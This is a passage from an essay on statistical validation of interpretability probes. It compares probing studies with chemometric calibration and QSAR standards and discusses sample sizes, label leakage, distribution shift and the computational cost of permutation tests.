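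By this rule, a ten-component model needs 66 samples for calibration and 40 for validation. The total of 106 is slightly more than the 100 statements in the invented example. If each of a probe's 4,096 weights counted as a component, the probe would need 24,582 statements for training and 16,384 for validation. That is too strict for a penalised probe, whose weights cannot vary freely, but it gives an idea of how far 100 statements fall short of what a chemist would consider enough.

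The European Medicines Agency's guideline on near-infrared methods, revised in 2014, requires drug companies seeking approval for such a method to define its scope and validate it on independent samples not used in calibration. After approval, they must monitor and maintain the model, and submit a new application for any change that goes beyond the approved scope.

For models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure, the member countries of the OECD agreed on five principles in 2004. A model intended for regulatory use should have:

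1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive ability
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

Researchers who train probes also make recommendations, but with different priorities. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, simple probes and interventions. They also recommend reporting results for all layers, distinguishing what a network encodes from what it uses, and checking that findings are stable across random seeds and data splits. They do not list grouped splits, an inner validation loop for modelling choices, or a test on separately collected data. The OECD principles treat a mechanistic explanation as optional. This difference fits the pattern in the table and is reasonable up to a point, since a chemist mainly wants correct predictions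 and an interpretability researcher wants to understand the network, but a probe used to monitor a model also has to predict correctly.

### What chemists publish

These standards apply to laboratories that claim to follow ASTM and companies seeking approval, but not to journal articles, and published models often fall short of them. *How not to develop a quantitative structure–activity or structure–property relationship* (Dearden, Cronin and Kaiser, 2009) lists 21 types of error that persist in the literature on such models, and takes some of its examples from the authors' own papers. The published equations that failed the test by Rücker and colleagues are further examples.

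In gene expression research, Dupuy and Simon (2007) examined 42 cancer studies published in 2004. Half had at least one of three basic flaws, one of which was incorrect cross-validation that made predictions look too accurate. Ambroise and McLachlan had described that error in 2002, but their warning was evidently not enough to change practice quickly.

The table does not show that probing papers are worse than chemometric ones, because a fair comparison would require auditing a similar sample of calibration papers by the same rules. A clearer difference between the fields is that some calibration models must pass an outside review before anyone may rely on them.

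### Cheap text and noiseless activations

Larger data sets solve some validation problems. With enough data, a probe no longer automatically fits arbitrary labels perfectly, and choosing the best layer or neurons inflates its results less. One could argue that researchers who train probes need fewer safeguards than chemists, because they can generate as much text as they like and activations contain no instrument noise.

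Yao and colleagues trained a probe on 250,000 texts from the Pile to predict complexity scores that GPT-4.1-mini had assigned. The smallest network they used, Pythia-70M, has 512 activations per layer, so there were nearly 500 training texts for every weight. On 10,000 test texts, the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.005 if the texts were independent.

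That precision does not show which information the probe uses. Every text had 1,024 tokens, which rules out length in tokens, but rare words or mathematical symbols may predict the scores just as well. Yao and colleagues compared the linear probe with two nonlinear models, which predicted the scores about as well, but not with a classifier that used only the text. This omission matters more for their claim that networks encode complexity than for their application, which uses the prediction to decide how many features a sparse autoencoder may activate. A prediction based on rare words might work there too.

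More data can make a misleading result look stronger. In the invented example, a classifier that used only statement length was right 69% of the time. That accuracy is 3.8 standard deviations above chance on 100 independent statements, and 38 on 10,000. The larger sample gives a smaller p-value, even though the classifier still uses only length and doesn't detect truth.

Jia and Mu found an error of this kind in their own labels. They inserted errors into a model's reasoning and first used keywords to classify what the model did next. Words such as "wait" and "actually" counted as a sign that the model had corrected itself. But some of the inserted errors contained such words, so the label partly depended on which kind of error they had inserted. A probe reached 99.9% accuracy on these labels. When a language model assigned the labels instead, the same type of probe reached 75.0% on the same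 activations. In a separate check, increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 5,000 changed the result by at most three points.

The new labels had errors too. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations, and their consensus agreed with the language model's labels on 76.0% of them. Agreement was 96.2% on the simpler question of whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. Generating more text would not have corrected either set of labels.

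Cheap text may also differ from the text that matters. Hai and Li describe a probe for gender with an AUROC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On a realistic collection, in which about seven of ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.70. Suppose that the probe ranks two sentences with different labels correctly whenever at least one of them mentions the attribute, and otherwise guesses. Both sentences lack it with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the highest possible AUROC is

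1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755

A million more pairs of the first kind would not raise this limit. Adding realistic sentences would make the estimate more precise, but slowly, because halving the uncertainty takes four times as many sentences.

The absence of noise helps even less, because it also makes it easier for a probe to use faint traces of a text's source or wording.

### The number of probe fits

Another objection is that the full set of checks costs too much. For the invented example, with 480 combinations of layer, token position and penalty, the number of fits is as follows:

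| Step | Probe fits |
|---|---|
| Double cross-validation | 9,605 |
| Final probe, chosen and trained on all 100 statements | 2,401 |
| Text-only baseline with five penalties | 105 |
| The full procedure on structured wrong labels | 9,605 |
| The full procedure on 199 shuffles | 1,911,395 |
| Refitting the probe while removing up to 100 directions | 100 |
| Bootstrap over topics and frozen external test | 0 |
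| Total | 1,933,211 |

At a hundredth of a second per fit, the permutation test takes five hours, and the other checks add about two minutes. If a researcher used six layers fixed in advance, as in *Telling FIBS*, with one token position and five penalties, double cross-validation would need 605 fits. Repeating it for each of 199 shuffles would bring the total to 121,000 fits, or about 20 minutes.

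Larger data sets make each fit slower, but there is a shortcut for some probes. Braun uses one whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so that each shuffle needs only one such multiplication. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, has this property. Without a constant term, its predictions for new activations X₂ are

ŷ = X₂X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹y

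where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Everything in front of y depends only on the activations, so the researcher can compute it once and reuse it for every shuffle. An inner fold of the invented example has 60 training and 20 test statements, which gives a matrix with 1,200 entries. All 9,600 inner fits and 200 labellings then take about 2.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The shortcut does not work for logistic regression, or if the procedure selects neurons by their labels.

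In Braun's simulations, a test that resampled the items without refitting the probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted it. The permutation test still left out the uncertainty in Braun's placebo correction. On real models, that uncertainty was 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as the spread of the shuffled results.

The amount of computation required also does not explain which safeguards are rare. Interventions are common in the table, although they require running the network again. To label their data, Mehrafarin and Konstas ran the network separately for every token of the written reasoning at each of three layers. Llama's reasoning averaged 197 tokens per question, so this took about 590 runs per question.

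Some safeguards take more work because they need new data or human labels. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no comparable set of questions that a model cannot have seen, and that one such set exists only because researchers commissioned it. But even a small external test set can expose a serious failure. With the 84 patient questions that Mishra and colleagues used, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.045 at chance performance, so their result for Qwen was more than four standard errors above 0.5.
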